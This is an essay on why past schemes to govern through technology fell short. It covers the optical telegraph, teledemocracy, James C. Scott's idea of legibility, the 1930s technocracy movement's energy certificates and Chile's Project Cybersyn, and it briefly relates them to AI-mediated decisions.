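# Why past plans to govern by technology failed, and what AI plans for collective decisions inherit

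## What are these proposals, and what counts as failure?

Techno-governance means making public or collective decisions mainly through a technical system, either in place of ordinary political bargaining or alongside it. The system may be a measurement scheme, a computer network, a website, a program that holds money and counts votes, or a language model. Reformers have proposed such systems for about a century, and the hopes behind them are older.

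The plans come from left and right, but they share an argument. Politics is slow, ignorant or corrupt because the people who decide cannot see what is going on, or because the people affected cannot reach them. A new instrument can now measure things or connect people far better than before, so decisions can improve without the usual haggling between parties, ministries and interests. The complaint about politics is often fair, and the instrument often works. The diagnosis is weaker, because a government may know what people want and decline to do it. The conclusion is also weak, because somebody still has to choose what to measure and what to do about the results.

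Reformers have acted on this argument in five main ways. The technocracy movement, briefly popular in North America in the 1930s, wanted engineers to run the economy. Cybernetic planners tried to apply cybernetics, the study of control and communication through feedback in machines, organisms and organisations, to national economies, in Chile's Project Cybersyn and in Soviet schemes for a planning network. Online democracy platforms are websites or apps where members or citizens propose, discuss, rank or vote on decisions. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that keeps its funds and voting rules in programs on a blockchain. Miller's *Reclaiming Technology for Democracy* describes the original form as an investment vehicle, in which people contributed money in return for tokens that let them vote on how to spend it. The newest approach is AI-mediated decisions. In AI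 mediation, a language model summarises views, drafts common statements or guides discussion. A language model can also serve as an AI delegate, which predicts a particular person's views and votes or argues on that person's behalf.

### Two centuries of the same hope

The French optical telegraph was a chain of towers, eight to ten kilometres apart, on which operators with telescopes read the position of jointed arms on the next tower and copied it. It ran continuously from 1794 to 1855, and in the 1840s it had more than 530 stations over almost 5,000 kilometres (Field, *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855*, 1994). When it was new, one philosopher thought it might solve Rousseau's puzzle of how a people too numerous to meet could govern itself (Peixoto, *The Algorithmic Hand*, 2025). But the revolutionary politician Bertrand Barère told the Convention in August 1794 that its great advantage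 was that only "certain individuals" would know what the messages were about (Wertheimer, *The Telegraphed Republic*). Crowds twice destroyed an early version, apparently because they feared it was helping the royalists. Napoleon's first message on the system after he took power in 1799 reported that Paris was quiet and the good citizens content.

*When the President at the Phone May Talk to All the People* (Collins, 1919) predicted that the "wireless telephone", meaning voice radio, would restore something like the daily assembly of the Greeks. Histories of these hopes often describe this newspaper article as a prophecy that the telephone, rather than radio, would bring back ancient Athens. But the hundred million citizens in the article only listen. A receiving set cost about $5, while the equipment for talking back was expensive and took some skill to use.

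Two-way cable television seemed to fix that, and in the 1980s its enthusiasts spoke of "teledemocracy". One of their models was a network in Reading, Pennsylvania, with centres around the county that could send television as well as receive it. It began as a research project to let elderly people discuss their problems with one another, according to an interview the Context Institute published. The political scientist Christopher Arterton reviewed the period's experiments and concluded that most citizens, probably around two-thirds, would not take part.

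An essay in The American Prospect, written during the 1992 presidential campaign, used Arterton's finding to criticize candidate Ross Perot's plan to put national problems to the public in electronic town meetings. Perot would explain the alternatives on television and viewers would choose, district by district. The essay asked who the "we" drawing up the alternatives would be. Whoever words the question strongly influences the answer. The essay also objected to Perot's idea that public opinion is a set of private preferences that already exist and only need to be measured well enough. It preferred the older view that people form their opinions in public, by arguing about a common problem.

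Gore (1994), then US vice president, told a telecommunications conference in Buenos Aires that the coming global network would bring "a new Athenian Age of democracy". He compared citizens to the processors in a parallel computer, each working on a small piece of the problem, and contrasted this with the old single-processor mainframe, which represented all-powerful central government. Gore included free expression, but in his account the combined conclusions of millions of people ultimately guide the system.

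Peixoto, who tells much of this history, thinks it applies to AI too. On this account, the case for treating AI differently is that it might make it easier for citizens to organise and harder for institutions to ignore them. Peixoto calls these applications speculative and says that none exists at scale.

### Legibility, and when it does harm

Measuring a society requires simplifying it. *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott, is the best-known account of the consequences. Scott calls the aim of this simplification legibility. Officials use tools such as tax registers and permanent surnames to reduce people and activities to categories that a central decision-maker can read and act on.

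Scott's model case is forestry in Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century. Officials feared a shortage of wood and wanted to know how much revenue the crown's forests could yield each year. One forester, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, sent assistants across a sample plot in a line, each carrying nails in five colours for five sizes of tree. They put a nail of the matching colour in every tree they passed. Beckmann subtracted the leftover nails of each colour from the starting number to count the trees of each size. Mathematicians then used the formula for the volume of a cone to calculate the timber in a standard tree of each size. With tables built on such figures, a forester could estimate the stock and growth of a whole forest from a few field tests.

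Foresters had so far simplified the forest only on paper, but they then made the forest itself resemble the tables. They cleared the underbrush and planted a single species, often Norway spruce, all of one age and in straight rows. The first crop did very well, and because a crop could take eighty years to mature, the method looked successful for a long time. The second crop grew badly. A forestry writer whom Scott quotes puts the loss of production at 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce. The first trees had been living off soil that the old mixed forest had built up, and clearing the dead wood and undergrowth had driven out many of the insects, birds and mammals that helped renew it. Foresters had mixed results when they put up nesting boxes and brought in ant colonies, which local schoolchildren looked after.

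Whether a project like this counts as a success depends on when we judge it and whose purposes we consider. An inspector who visited after sixty years would have called it a success, but a peasant would have disagreed from the start, having lost the grazing, food and medicines that the old forest supplied.

Scott says plainly that simplification is not bad. *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), his short restatement of the argument, gives an example. People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road. In Guilford the same road is the Durham Road, and several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road. These names work well for residents, but an ambulance dispatcher can't tell which road a caller bleeding on "the Durham Road" means, so the state calls this one Route 77.

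The same essay describes a case somewhere between the ambulance and the spruce. From the 1790s until 1917, France taxed houses by their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from the street to estimate a house's size. This measure changed the houses themselves, because peasants responded by building them with as few openings as possible, and the peasants' health suffered for generations.

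Scott argues that simplification leads to disaster on the scale of Soviet collectivisation or the forced resettlement of Tanzanian villagers only when it combines with three other conditions: what he calls high modernism, an uncritical faith that experts can redesign society on scientific lines; an authoritarian state willing to impose the design by force; and a civil society too weak to resist. He thinks the same faith could lead to useful reform where planners had to negotiate with organised citizens. DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One’s Intellectual Roots*, places Scott's book at the end of the Austrian economists' long fight against central planning, which included Friedrich Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge. Scott resists being grouped with the Austrians because he thinks large firms and markets simplify as ruthlessly as states, and says that in markets "money talks, not people".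 The remark fits DAOs fairly well, since their votes usually come with governance tokens, digital assets that anyone can buy and sell.

Most of the projects in this history do not meet Scott's conditions. Police never forced anyone to use an online platform, for example. His theory of catastrophe therefore explains little about them, but his more modest argument that every formal scheme depends on informal know-how its rules leave out still applies. This dependence is why workers can bring a factory to a halt by following the rulebook to the letter. In a voluntary system, people whose concerns do not fit the categories can leave instead of resisting. To find out whether a system's demands for legibility are doing damage, one can list what people must supply, or change about themselves, before the system will work. One can then look for facts that the decision needed but the categories left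 out, and for people who have changed their behavior to suit the measure, as French peasants did with their windows.

### Capture, collapse and uptake

Capture is control of a decision system by a few people or organisations who use it for their own ends. The first step in testing for it is to count the smallest number of participants who could together pass a decision, block one, rewrite the rules or set the agenda. The second is to check who got their way when those participants' interests differed from everyone else's. A small number in the first step is only a warning, because a few diligent volunteers may run a system in everybody's interest, and Perot might have framed every question fairly.

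Participation collapse is a fall in participation so steep that the system no longer represents the people it claims to represent. Low turnout alone is not collapse, and past participation was less consistent than reformers suppose. According to figures from Jane Mansbridge's study of New England town meetings, reported in The American Prospect, attendance in seventeenth-century Dedham, Massachusetts, typically passed 70 percent, but only some sixty men were eligible, all of them lived within a mile, absentees paid a fine, and a town crier called at their houses. Sudbury, which had no fines, averaged 46 percent in the 1650s. Showing a collapse requires tracking the share of eligible people who take part over time, and comparing those who still take part with those who do not. A small number of participants can still have a claim to represent the public. In a citizens' assembly, organisers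 choose a group by lot to learn about an issue, deliberate and recommend a decision. Ireland's had 99 members, and its claim to represent the country rested on how they were chosen. Even that claim has limits, since Peixoto points out that most such assemblies are too small to be statistically representative.

Uptake is what the body with authority does with the output of a participatory process. There can be none even when everything else goes well. In Taiwan, civic technologists set up an online process called vTaiwan after the protests of 2014 to help shape new laws, and it became famous. But Karen Yu, a member of parliament, told Miller that such platforms had no "real authority"; it was still parliament that passed the laws. Peixoto makes a similar point about the United States, where universal background checks for gun buyers have broad support but the legislation has stalled, and better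 knowledge of what the public wants would not change that.

Counting adopted recommendations is a poor test of uptake. Peixoto notes that governments send polite acknowledgements or pick the proposals they find easiest to accept. If a ministry accepts nine proposals out of ten but had already planned all nine, the process has not changed its plans. A better test is to record the authority's position before the recommendations are issued, track what happens to each one (adopted, altered, refused with reasons, ignored), and give most weight to those the authority did not want. Ireland's assembly on abortion does well on this test because its proposals shaped a referendum that overturned the ban, though the proposals got their force from the voters' approval.

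### Five outcomes that pass for failure

People mean different things when they say a project "failed." Some projects were never built. Perot's electronic town meetings stayed a campaign proposal, which is evidence about money and politics in 1992 but not about how such meetings would have gone. Other projects opened but went unused. That is more informative, because people had the chance to use them and didn't, but it leaves open whether the tool was bad or whether using it made no difference to anything.

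People used some systems for purposes other than the intended one. The optical telegraph carried government dispatches for sixty years, though it did not let people across France converse as a group. A change of purpose need not be a loss. The network in Reading started as a service for the elderly and became a model for civic television.

A captured system is harder to spot from outside, because its activity figures may look healthy even when a few people decide what the proposals and votes lead to. Some projects end for external reasons, such as a coup, a budget cut or a better invention. Chile's military, for example, ended Cybersyn along with the government that had commissioned it. Such an ending leaves the design only partly tested, so it has to be judged on what the project had done by then. Outcomes also overlap. A platform may shut down years after its users left, in which case the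 closing date is a poor guide to the cause.

Explaining why projects failed requires comparing them with similar projects that survived, not just sorting the failures into types. A feature can count as a cause only if it is more common among the failures than among the survivors, and even then something else may have caused both the feature and the failure. For example, if twenty failed projects all forced people into standard categories, but twenty that lasted did too, the categories alone would not explain the failures. Censuses, property registers and numbered roads all use such categories and have lasted.

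Scott's book has this difficulty. He chose disasters to make a strong case, and he cut a chapter on the Tennessee Valley Authority, the American regional development agency, to save space. He regarded the agency as a high-modernist experiment. Because it operated in a democracy, it could have shown how much of the harm elsewhere came from the authoritarian state and how much from the planning.

Lists of past technological hopes for democracy are selective too. Writers remember Collins's lines about Athens because they are embarrassing, but they rarely mention the forecast in the same article that presidents would soon speak to the country by wireless. Warren Harding made the first such broadcast in 1922, three years after the article.

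## Why did the technocracy movement of the 1930s fade so fast?

The technocracy movement wanted to put engineers in charge and replace money with certificates measured in units of energy. Newspapers made it famous in the second half of 1932 and had mostly lost interest by the end of January 1933. Its fame faded much faster than its membership, which probably peaked at the end of the decade.

### From Veblen's engineers to Columbia University

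Much of the idea of technocracy came from the economist Thorstein Veblen. In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), he argued that business owners held back production to keep prices profitable, and that the engineers who ran industry could run it better without them. He imagined a "soviet of technicians" taking charge, though not soon. The technicians would first have to explain themselves to the public and reach an understanding with the workers in transport and the main industries.

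The movement's leader was Howard Scott (no relation to James C. Scott, who wrote about legibility). *The Technocrats 1919-1967* (Adair, 1970), a thesis that draws on a year among Vancouver's technocrats, follows him from 1920, when he became chief engineer of a small New York group called the Technical Alliance. Its prospectus listed Veblen as a member, but a colleague of Veblen's wrote that nobody had consulted most of the people on the list. The Alliance studied waste in several industries and broke up in 1921, after Scott declined to hand over its account books. Guido Marx, whom Veblen had invited from California to lecture, doubted that Scott was a trained technician and noted that the industrial survey Scott wanted would need the staff of a census bureau.

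Scott began a smaller version of his survey about ten years later. Walter Rautenstrauch, the head of industrial engineering at Columbia University, gave him a room, and an architects' relief committee supplied twenty or thirty unemployed draftsmen. They set out to chart a century of American industry and farming by output, employment and energy used. They planned 3,000 charts and had finished about 150 by August 1932. Scott concluded from the charts that machines were displacing workers faster than the economy could re-employ them, and that unemployment would rise until the "price system" collapsed.

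The survey's startling numbers come partly from how it measured work. According to Time, which profiled Scott in December 1932, the technocrats counted a man's eight-hour day as 1.5 million foot-pounds of work, or a little over half a kilowatt-hour. By that measure, one horsepower equals about ten men, so they could announce that the billion horsepower of American industry did the work of ten billion people. The arithmetic is right, but it compares only physical power, and most of the jobs people feared losing took more than muscle.

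### Seven months of fame

Scott first presented his findings on 15 June 1932, at a meeting of the American Statistical Association in New York. By December technocracy was in magazines, sermons and radio jokes. One West Coast press reported selling 10,000 copies of a pamphlet in two days. The Technocrats Magazine (1933) offered readers a choice between thirty million unemployed and an income of $20,000 a year for every family.

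Then reporters looked into Scott's past. Time found that he had run a small paint and floor-polish business, and that a wartime employer had dropped him for producing nothing. Former associates had wrongly believed he held a German doctorate. On 13 January 1933 he had a chance to answer his critics in a speech to some 400 bankers, industrialists and artists at the Hotel Pierre in New York, broadcast nationwide by radio. By most accounts he rambled. On what should happen next, he said that technocracy had "no theory of the assumption of power".

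Columbia's president, Nicholas Murray Butler, had praised the technocrats' data in his annual report, according to *Time*, but five days after the speech he said the university had only given them space. On 24 January the *New York Times* reported that Rautenstrauch and three colleagues had broken with Scott, and on 29 January it described technocracy as a cult on the wane.

The split produced two rival organisations. The Continental Committee on Technocracy, which the writer Harold Loeb came to direct, wanted reforms under elected governments. Scott had his own organisation, Technocracy Inc., and expected to replace elected government altogether.

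### How energy certificates would work

The fullest account of the plan is Technocracy, Inc.'s *Technocracy Study Course* (1934), a textbook written largely by the geophysicist M. King Hubbert. Its twenty-first lesson, in the version on the website of the *2010 On Line Technocracy Study Course project* (2010), describes how a council called the Continental Control would allocate energy. The council would first consider the continent's equipment, fuel and building needs and decide how much energy people could use over the next two years. It would then subtract the energy needed for new factories, roads, schools, hospitals, local transport and the care of children. The rest would go to making goods and services for adults, and every adult would receive an equal share of it. The lesson gives the example of 100,000 kilogram calories per person per day, about 116 kilowatt-hours.

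The technocrats planned to separate pay from work because they thought machines had made hours of labour irrelevant to output. People would probably work from age 25 to 45 and draw the same income until they died.

Only the person named on a certificate could use it, which was meant to stop people from accumulating claims and buying control of the system. Certificates would also expire after two years, because the planners would budget for one period at a time. If people could save certificates, they might all spend them at once in a later period and demand more than the factories had energy to make. The term was two years because the slowest production cycle considered, which included Cuban sugar cane, took somewhat more than one year. If people left part of their allowance unspent, the coal it would have used would stay in the ground as society's savings.

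Officials would price a good by dividing the energy a factory used by the number of items it made. A factory that used 50,000 kilowatt-hours in a month to produce 5,000 pairs of shoes would sell them at 10 kilowatt-hours a pair, and that price could change only if the production process changed.

*The Energy Certificate* (Fezer, 1938), a Technocracy Inc. pamphlet, describes a blast furnace worker who spends 23 of his remaining 13,090 units on a pair of shoes. A machine marks his certificate with the size, width and style of the shoes and the minute of the sale. The certificate already shows his sex, age group, district and job, down to his number among the 22 men in his unit. Used certificates would go to a central office, which could tabulate what every group was buying. The *Study Course* compares this to the instrument panel of a power plant. The system is an extreme case of legibility,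 because every purchase would add to the record. The later *Technocracy Study Course Supplement to lesson 21* suggests that the certificates could also help officials who needed to know a citizen's location and movements.

### What an energy price leaves out

Suppose a shop has 50 pairs of boots and 50 pairs of sandals, and each pair took 10 kilowatt-hours to make. A hundred people each have 10 kilowatt-hours to spend on footwear. It is a wet autumn and they all want boots. Boots and sandals cost the same, so the first 50 people get boots, the other 50 go without, and the sandals stay on the shelf. The price of boots cannot rise, because making them takes no more energy than before.

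In an ordinary market, boots would become more expensive and sandals cheaper. Some people would settle for sandals, and the manufacturer would have a reason to switch production to boots. Because the technocrats' plan already made incomes equal, they could have let prices move without much of the usual unfairness of the boots going to the rich. They ruled this out because they wanted price to be a physical measurement.

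Their records did give them a partial answer. The central office would see within days that boots had run out and sandals had not, and could order more boots. But the records would show fifty pairs sold whether 51 people had wanted them or 500. A waiting list would help with the count, but it would not distinguish someone who needs boots for work from someone who would like a second pair, since both could join without giving anything up.

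The technocrats' main answer was abundance. If the shop stocks 100 pairs each of boots and sandals, everyone gets boots. This takes 2,000 kilowatt-hours instead of 1,000, half of it for sandals that nobody wants, but a society could accept that waste for standard goods that take little energy to make. The *Study Course* argues that most people could not use up their energy allowance, because a day has only 24 hours and they sleep for a third of them.

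The lesson's own figures make this doubtful. It says a Ford goes about 15 miles on a gallon of gasoline. A gallon holds roughly 34 kilowatt-hours, so driving about 50 miles would use up the day's allowance in its illustration. A richer continent could set the allowance higher, but people could also drive further.

Extra energy also cannot relieve scarcity that has other causes, such as the limited number of houses beside a particular lake. Fezer leaves human effort out of the calculation because it makes up less than 2 percent of the energy used. An hour with the best violin teacher on the continent would then cost about as much as an hour with the worst, since both prices would cover only the heat and light for the room, and far more people would want the best teacher than that teacher had time for. In the same pamphlet, Fezer concedes that the certificate is "not applicable to any society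 operating under scarcity conditions". Abundance therefore had to exist before the certificates could work, and planners could not use the certificates to find where it was missing.

Even energy, the unit itself, is a less reliable measure of value than it looks. A power station loses much of the heat in its coal when it makes electricity, and nobody turns the electricity back into coal. *Energy and Economic Theory* points out that where such losses are large, industry converts energy in only one direction. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is then worth more than a kilowatt-hour of coal, so a planner who adds them together is making a hidden judgement about value, even though the total looks like a physical measurement. This objection applies to any single physical measure of value and doesn't depend on the wider debate about planning without prices.

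### Why the public lost interest

These flaws probably did little to end the craze. Time had mentioned "erg" tokens in 1932, but Technocracy Inc. did not publish the full design until 1934, after most of the public had lost interest.

The New Deal also came too late to start the decline, though Temple's *Technocracy* (1944), a hostile Marxist critique, holds that Franklin Roosevelt's new agencies drew public attention away from the movement. The press had already turned against technocracy when Roosevelt took office on 4 March 1933. From Christmas to 28 January, the *New York Times* ran 18 articles in favour of it and 38 against, by a count that Adair reproduces. The New Deal does help explain why public interest never recovered. It also employed some of the technocrats. In 1934 Loeb's Continental Committee sought federal money for a survey of what American industry could produce, and Loeb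 directed the survey for $45 a week.

The disputed figures fit the timing better. In The Harvard Crimson's *Technocracy Scored by Mason as Nation's Newest Fad for Depression Struck Americans*, the economist E. S. Mason cited reports that the technocrats had overstated the growth in steel output per hour of labour twentyfold. Temple describes a road-building machine that Scott said laid eight miles a day with two workers. Scott left out the thirty-five trucks that had to feed it and the large gang building the approach lanes. Such errors hurt this movement more than they would have hurt others because it based its authority on measurement. They did not show that the underlying worry was wrong. Mason himself thought unemployment caused by machines was a growing problem, and in 1933 the Virginia Quarterly Review called the technocrats' main allegation accurate.

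Scott's credentials mattered for a similar reason. Few people could check an energy chart, so they relied on the engineer and the university behind it. Within about six weeks, they lost confidence in Scott and the university withdrew its support. Scott still led Technocracy Inc. for more than thirty years after the exposure, among people who had every chance to read about his past.

The movement's failure to explain how it would gain power seems to matter more than any of these. A listener whom Scott had convinced in January 1933 had no candidate to vote for and no bill to support. The *Study Course* later explained how the engineers would govern, but not how they would get into office, and the plan for governing was hardly reassuring. There would be no elections, and superiors would appoint people to every job, as in the Bell telephone system. About a hundred directors would sit on the Continental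 Control and choose one of themselves as Continental Director, who would serve until retirement. Only a two-thirds majority could overrule or remove him, so the Director and some 34 allies could settle any question for the continent.

The telephone comparison also obscures a political choice. Engineers can test a circuit because everyone agrees that the call should go through. No experiment can show how energy should be divided between hospitals and roads, but the Continental Control would decide that before anyone received a certificate. American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia* raises the question of why engineers with supreme power would be more disinterested than other people. The technocrats had no way to check whether the engineers were disinterested, or to act on what they found.

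### Technocracy Inc. and the ideas that survived

Technocracy Inc. kept its membership figures secret, even from its members. American Heritage says the technocracy clubs of early 1933 may have had a quarter of a million members. The rival Continental Committee claimed as many members that May, a figure Adair calls clearly inflated.

A list of Technocracy Inc. sections for 1938 to 1941, compiled by the sociologist Henry Elsner, allows a rough estimate of the later membership. It has about 115 towns and cities, and each section needed at least 25 members, which implies a minimum of about 2,900. The real total was probably much higher, since city sections could be large and the list omits many study groups, but this is weak evidence of a mass movement. The organisation's own reports are little help. For example, the Vancouver section once announced growth of 461 percent without giving the starting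 figure.

Adair dates the movement's peak to 1938–1940. By then members had a salute and an emblem, and some copied Scott by wearing grey suits and driving grey cars. Scott had predicted that the price system would collapse by 1940, then moved the date up to 1937, and then settled on some time before 1940. Canada banned the organisation from June 1940 to October 1943. In the United States, the organisation spent heavily on newspaper advertisements calling for total wartime conscription of people, industry and money, and for a time it proposed Scott as director of defence. Critics called the movement fascist, and it never recovered its pre-war momentum.

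Some of the movement's ideas remained influential after it faded. Abbott (2013), in *1930s Post-Scarcity Dreams*, finds its influence today mainly in the Zeitgeist Movement and the Venus Project, two groups that also want to replace the money economy with technical planning for abundance. Abbott values the technocrats' attack on waste but thinks that abundance for everyone would require a political struggle, which Scott hoped to avoid. Energy accounting also came back, without the certificates. Berndt (1982), in *From technocracy to net energy analysis*, places the movement among the energy theories of value that have recurred over time. Hubbert returned to the oil industry, and in 1956 he used the growth curves that had appeared throughout the *Study Course* to forecast when American oil production would peak.

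## What did Project Cybersyn do, and why did it fall short of its aims?

Through Project Cybersyn (Synco in Spanish), Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile tried to manage its newly nationalised industries with telex machines, a computer and ideas from cybernetics. Its engineers had a government to work with, unlike Howard Scott forty years earlier. Work began in November 1971 and ended with the military coup of 11 September 1973. By then the government relied on the telex machines, but the computer had done little to help anyone run a factory, and most factory workers knew nothing about the project.

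### The problem after nationalisation

Allende won the presidency in 1970 on a promise to build socialism through elections and existing law, starting with the largest companies. By the end of 1971, the state had taken over more than 150 enterprises, including twelve of the twenty largest in the country, according to Eden Medina's *Rethinking algorithmic regulation* (2015). Allende told Congress in May 1973 that the state's share of manufacturing output had grown from 3 percent in 1970 to more than 30 percent (Senado de Chile, *Mensaje presidencial 1973*, 1973).

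The government did not fully control the takeover of firms. Medina (2014) reports in *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* that fewer than a quarter of the firms taken over in the first year had been on the government's own list. Workers sometimes seized factories against Allende's wishes. The government sent in managers, called interventors, to run the firms. The parties in Allende's coalition divided these posts equally, regardless of how many capable people each party had. Many interventors did the job well, but others were unqualified or corrupt, and workers at times refused to listen to a manager from a rival party. Real wages in industry had risen by about 30 percent in a year, and people were starting to buy more than the factories could make. Economic statistics took about six months to collect.

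Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer, had the third-highest post at CORFO, the state development corporation in charge of nationalisation. As a student he had worked for the consulting firm of Stafford Beer, a British manager who applied cybernetics to companies, and in July 1971 he wrote to ask for Beer's advice. Beer offered to come himself. Over the next two years he made eleven trips to Chile of about two weeks each, at $500 a day.

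### Beer's viable system model

Beer believed that every organisation able to survive in a changing world has the same five-part structure, which he worked out from the human nervous system. In a state textile company, for example, the mills are system 1. System 2 passes figures about their work between the mills and up to system 3, the director of operations, who keeps the mills running smoothly together. System 4 plans for the future, which nobody did in most Chilean firms. System 5 is the head of the company, who decides its general direction and how much it produces.

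The mills run themselves from day to day. The higher levels, systems 4 and 5, step in only when a mill has a serious problem that the director of operations cannot fix within a set time.

Beer had a technical reason for this restraint, which he took from the cybernetician Ross Ashby. Ashby's law of requisite variety holds that a controller needs as many different responses as the system it controls has states. If a company has ten mills and each can be in any of twenty conditions on a given day, there are 20^10 (about ten trillion) possible combinations. No head office can prepare a response to each, but each mill needs only twenty responses to manage itself. On this argument, local autonomy is a practical necessity, whatever one thinks of it politically.

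The same five-part structure repeats at every scale up to the nation. A mill has its own five systems, and the company is one part of a textile sector, which belongs to CORFO, which belongs to the government. But the model leaves many decisions open. Beer accepted that the centre would sometimes have to sacrifice one division's needs to those of others, and somebody had to decide how long a factory could struggle before outsiders stepped in. Beer called setting these time limits "designing freedom".

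Beer explained all this to Allende on 12 November 1971. Allende had trained as a pathologist and followed the biology easily. When Beer reached the nation's system 5, which he had reserved for the president, Allende said, "At last, the people." This is Beer's recollection, which his interpreter later confirmed. Allende also told Beer that the system must decentralise, involve workers and work against bureaucracy. In October 1972, Beer added his own economic target, writing that Chilean industry should reach full capacity within a year.

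### The four parts, as designed and as built

Cybernet, the telex network, was the only one of the four parts that the government came to use regularly. A telex machine is a typewriter that sends text over a line to another telex machine. The state telecommunications company had 400 of them in storage, which the previous government had bought and never installed (Medina, *Project Cybersyn*). The team planned to link every nationalised firm to CORFO's headquarters in Santiago. Beer's early reports described real-time control, but in practice each firm sent figures once a day, and the engineers were constantly frustrated by having to remind managers to send them. The team sometimes won managers over by offering a free telex machine, and private factory owners who heard of the offer asked to join too.

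The figures went to Cyberstride, a set of statistical programs. In the late 1960s Chile had fewer than fifty computers. The state computing company, ECOM, owned four mainframes and could give the project only shared time on one of them, so the team could not collect everything. Engineers visited each factory, drew a flow chart of its operations and chose a few of the most important indicators, such as energy, key raw materials and the share of workers absent, which the team treated as a measure of "social unease". *The State Machine* (Medina 2005) puts the number at about five per plant, and Beer thought five to seven were enough. Medina's 2015 paper gives ten to twelve. By any of these counts, the system required far less data than Technocracy Inc. had wanted from every buyer of a pair of shoes.

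The engineers set a normal range for each indicator, and Cyberstride estimated the cause of unusual readings. Suppose a mill that normally uses 100 bales of cotton a day reports 80. A machine may have broken down for a day, or production may have fallen for good. If one-day faults are three times as common as lasting falls, and either would produce this reading, the odds are still 3 to 1 in favour of a fault. The next day the mill reports 79. If a figure that low is twenty times likelier after a lasting fall than after a repaired fault, the odds become 20 to 3 in favour of a lasting fall, a probability of about 87 percent. Cyberstride used Bayesian methods of this general kind to distinguish passing anomalies from sudden steps and from linear or exponential trends, and it revised its forecast as new figures came in. The London office of the consultants Arthur Andersen wrote a temporary version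 while Chilean engineers prepared the permanent one. The first printout came on 21 March 1972.

CHECO, short for "Chilean economy", was a simulator on which officials could try out policies before adopting them. A British engineer, Ron Anderton, did most of the work in England, and a Chilean team checked his calculations. They tested the model on national statistics, got poor results and blamed the age of the statistics. By September 1972 they had a tentative model of the whole economy, but in Beer's words "no-one was anxious to place reliance on the results". CHECO never got past the experimental stage.

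People remember Project Cybersyn for its operations room. Seven fibreglass chairs stood in a circle in a six-sided room, with buttons in the armrests that changed the pictures on the wall. There was no table, because Beer thought that paper got in the way of conversation. The screens looked electronic, but slide projectors behind the wall projected the images, and graphic designers drew the charts by hand. The whole system was due in October 1972, but the prototype room was not ready until the end of December. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2012) describes Allende's visit on 30 December. Members of the team recalled that the electrical system shorted when he first sat in a chair and pressed a button. The room never went into regular operation.

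### What happened to an alert

The Yarur cotton mill was among the first factories in the system. Suppose a quarter of its workers stay away one Monday. The mill sends its figures by telex to CORFO's headquarters, where ECOM staff copy them onto punch cards and feed them into the mainframe. Cyberstride detects that absenteeism is outside the normal range.

Beer's design gives the people closest to a problem the first chance to solve it, so the warning then goes back only to the interventor at Yarur, who has a fixed time, say five days, to deal with it. If the workers are still away on the sixth day, the Cyberstride team informs the textile committee at CORFO. A problem the committee can't solve goes to CORFO's general management, then to a meeting of senior officials in the operations room, and finally to the head of CORFO.

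The engineers who ran the system remembered it differently. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office received the figures every afternoon, ran them through the computer and sent the results to the telex room at CORFO without notifying the interventors. In the slightly different account in Medina's book, quoted in the statistician Cosma Shalizi's notes *Project Cybersyn* (2022), the staff alerted the factory, the CORFO telex room and the project's director, Raúl Espejo, at the same time. The accounts disagree about when the factory heard, but in both of them the centre knew before the interventor's allotted time began. CORFO might still have chosen to leave the factory alone, but nothing in the equipment made it wait, and Medina points out that somebody in the telex room only had to walk down the hall to pass on the news.

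The warnings were also slow. The project first used an IBM computer in such heavy demand that results could take more than 48 hours, so the team moved to a less busy Burroughs mainframe. Shalizi concludes that the delay between taking a measurement and getting feedback remained too long for Cyberstride to catch problems early, as it was meant to.

Even a fast warning would have been of limited use to the mill, because an interventor at Yarur would already have known that a quarter of the workers were missing. Cyberstride could perhaps have revealed a slow trend, such as a gradual rise in the coal needed for each bolt of cloth, but much of what it reported would have been news only to people outside the factory. The managers did the daily work of sending figures while the centre got most of the benefit, which may be why the managers needed so many reminders. Vicente Poblete, who had been Yarur's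 general manager, did not remember the computer system when Medina interviewed him in 2003. This is weak evidence, since he was old and confused about some of the period, but he did remember other things about the mill.

### How much of industry took part

In May 1973 the government reported that Cybersyn covered 26.7 percent of nationalised industries. Medina gives this figure twice, and the two passages do not quite agree. In one, it directly follows a plan to connect thirty enterprises by August 1972 and reads like the next target. In the other, these industries, which brought in half of the sector's revenue, had already joined the system to some degree. Both passages cite Allende's message to Congress of 21 May 1973. Allende was presumably describing the situation at the time, so the figure is probably a result rather than a target. However, the government did the counting, and "to some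 degree" is a loose standard that a factory might have met with a telex machine and no working computer model.

The number of factories behind the percentage is less certain. Medina says it was more than a hundred, which implies a total of at least 375. But Allende speaks of "more than 200" enterprises in the state sector in the Senado de Chile record, and 26.7 percent of 200 is 53. The larger total may include separate plants, or companies that the state only partly owned. The revenue share makes more sense. If about a quarter of the firms earned half the revenue, the average firm in the system earned nearly three times as much as the average firm outside it, so the team had apparently begun with the larger firms.

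### The strike of October 1972

In October 1972 some 40,000 truck owners stopped work. Their association had objected to a planned state trucking company, and the protest grew into an attempt to halt the economy. Shopkeepers, bank clerks and professional associations joined in, and the United States government helped fund the strikers. Some truckers blocked the roads to keep others from driving.

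Flores proposed a command centre in the presidential palace that would bring together the president, the cabinet, the party leaders and the trade unions. He set up further centres for transport, energy, food supply and other fields, connected by the telex machines. The network carried about 2,000 messages a day. The government used them to track which roads were open, where its trucks were and which places were short of fuel or raw materials. Gustavo Silva, who was responsible for energy at CORFO, credited the network with coordinating about 200 trucks whose drivers stayed loyal. With one truck for every 200 strikers, the government could not replace the missing transport, but good information let it send the trucks where deliveries mattered most.

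The government's response to the strike did not use Cyberstride, the simulator or the operations room, which did not exist yet. Shalizi thinks the main advantage of telex over the telephone was that it left a written record, and that telegrams would have worked as well. Medina compares the response to an organism adapting to its surroundings, in line with Beer's theory. But the strike is poor evidence for that theory, because any government with enough telex machines might have organised itself in much the same way.

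The strike ended on 2 November through a political compromise. Allende brought senior military officers into his cabinet and made temporary concessions to the conservatives without giving up his programme. The network had helped the government hold out until then and probably improved its bargaining position, but some later accounts exaggerate its role by suggesting that it broke the strike. Allende later told Congress that the strike had cost more than 200 million dollars.

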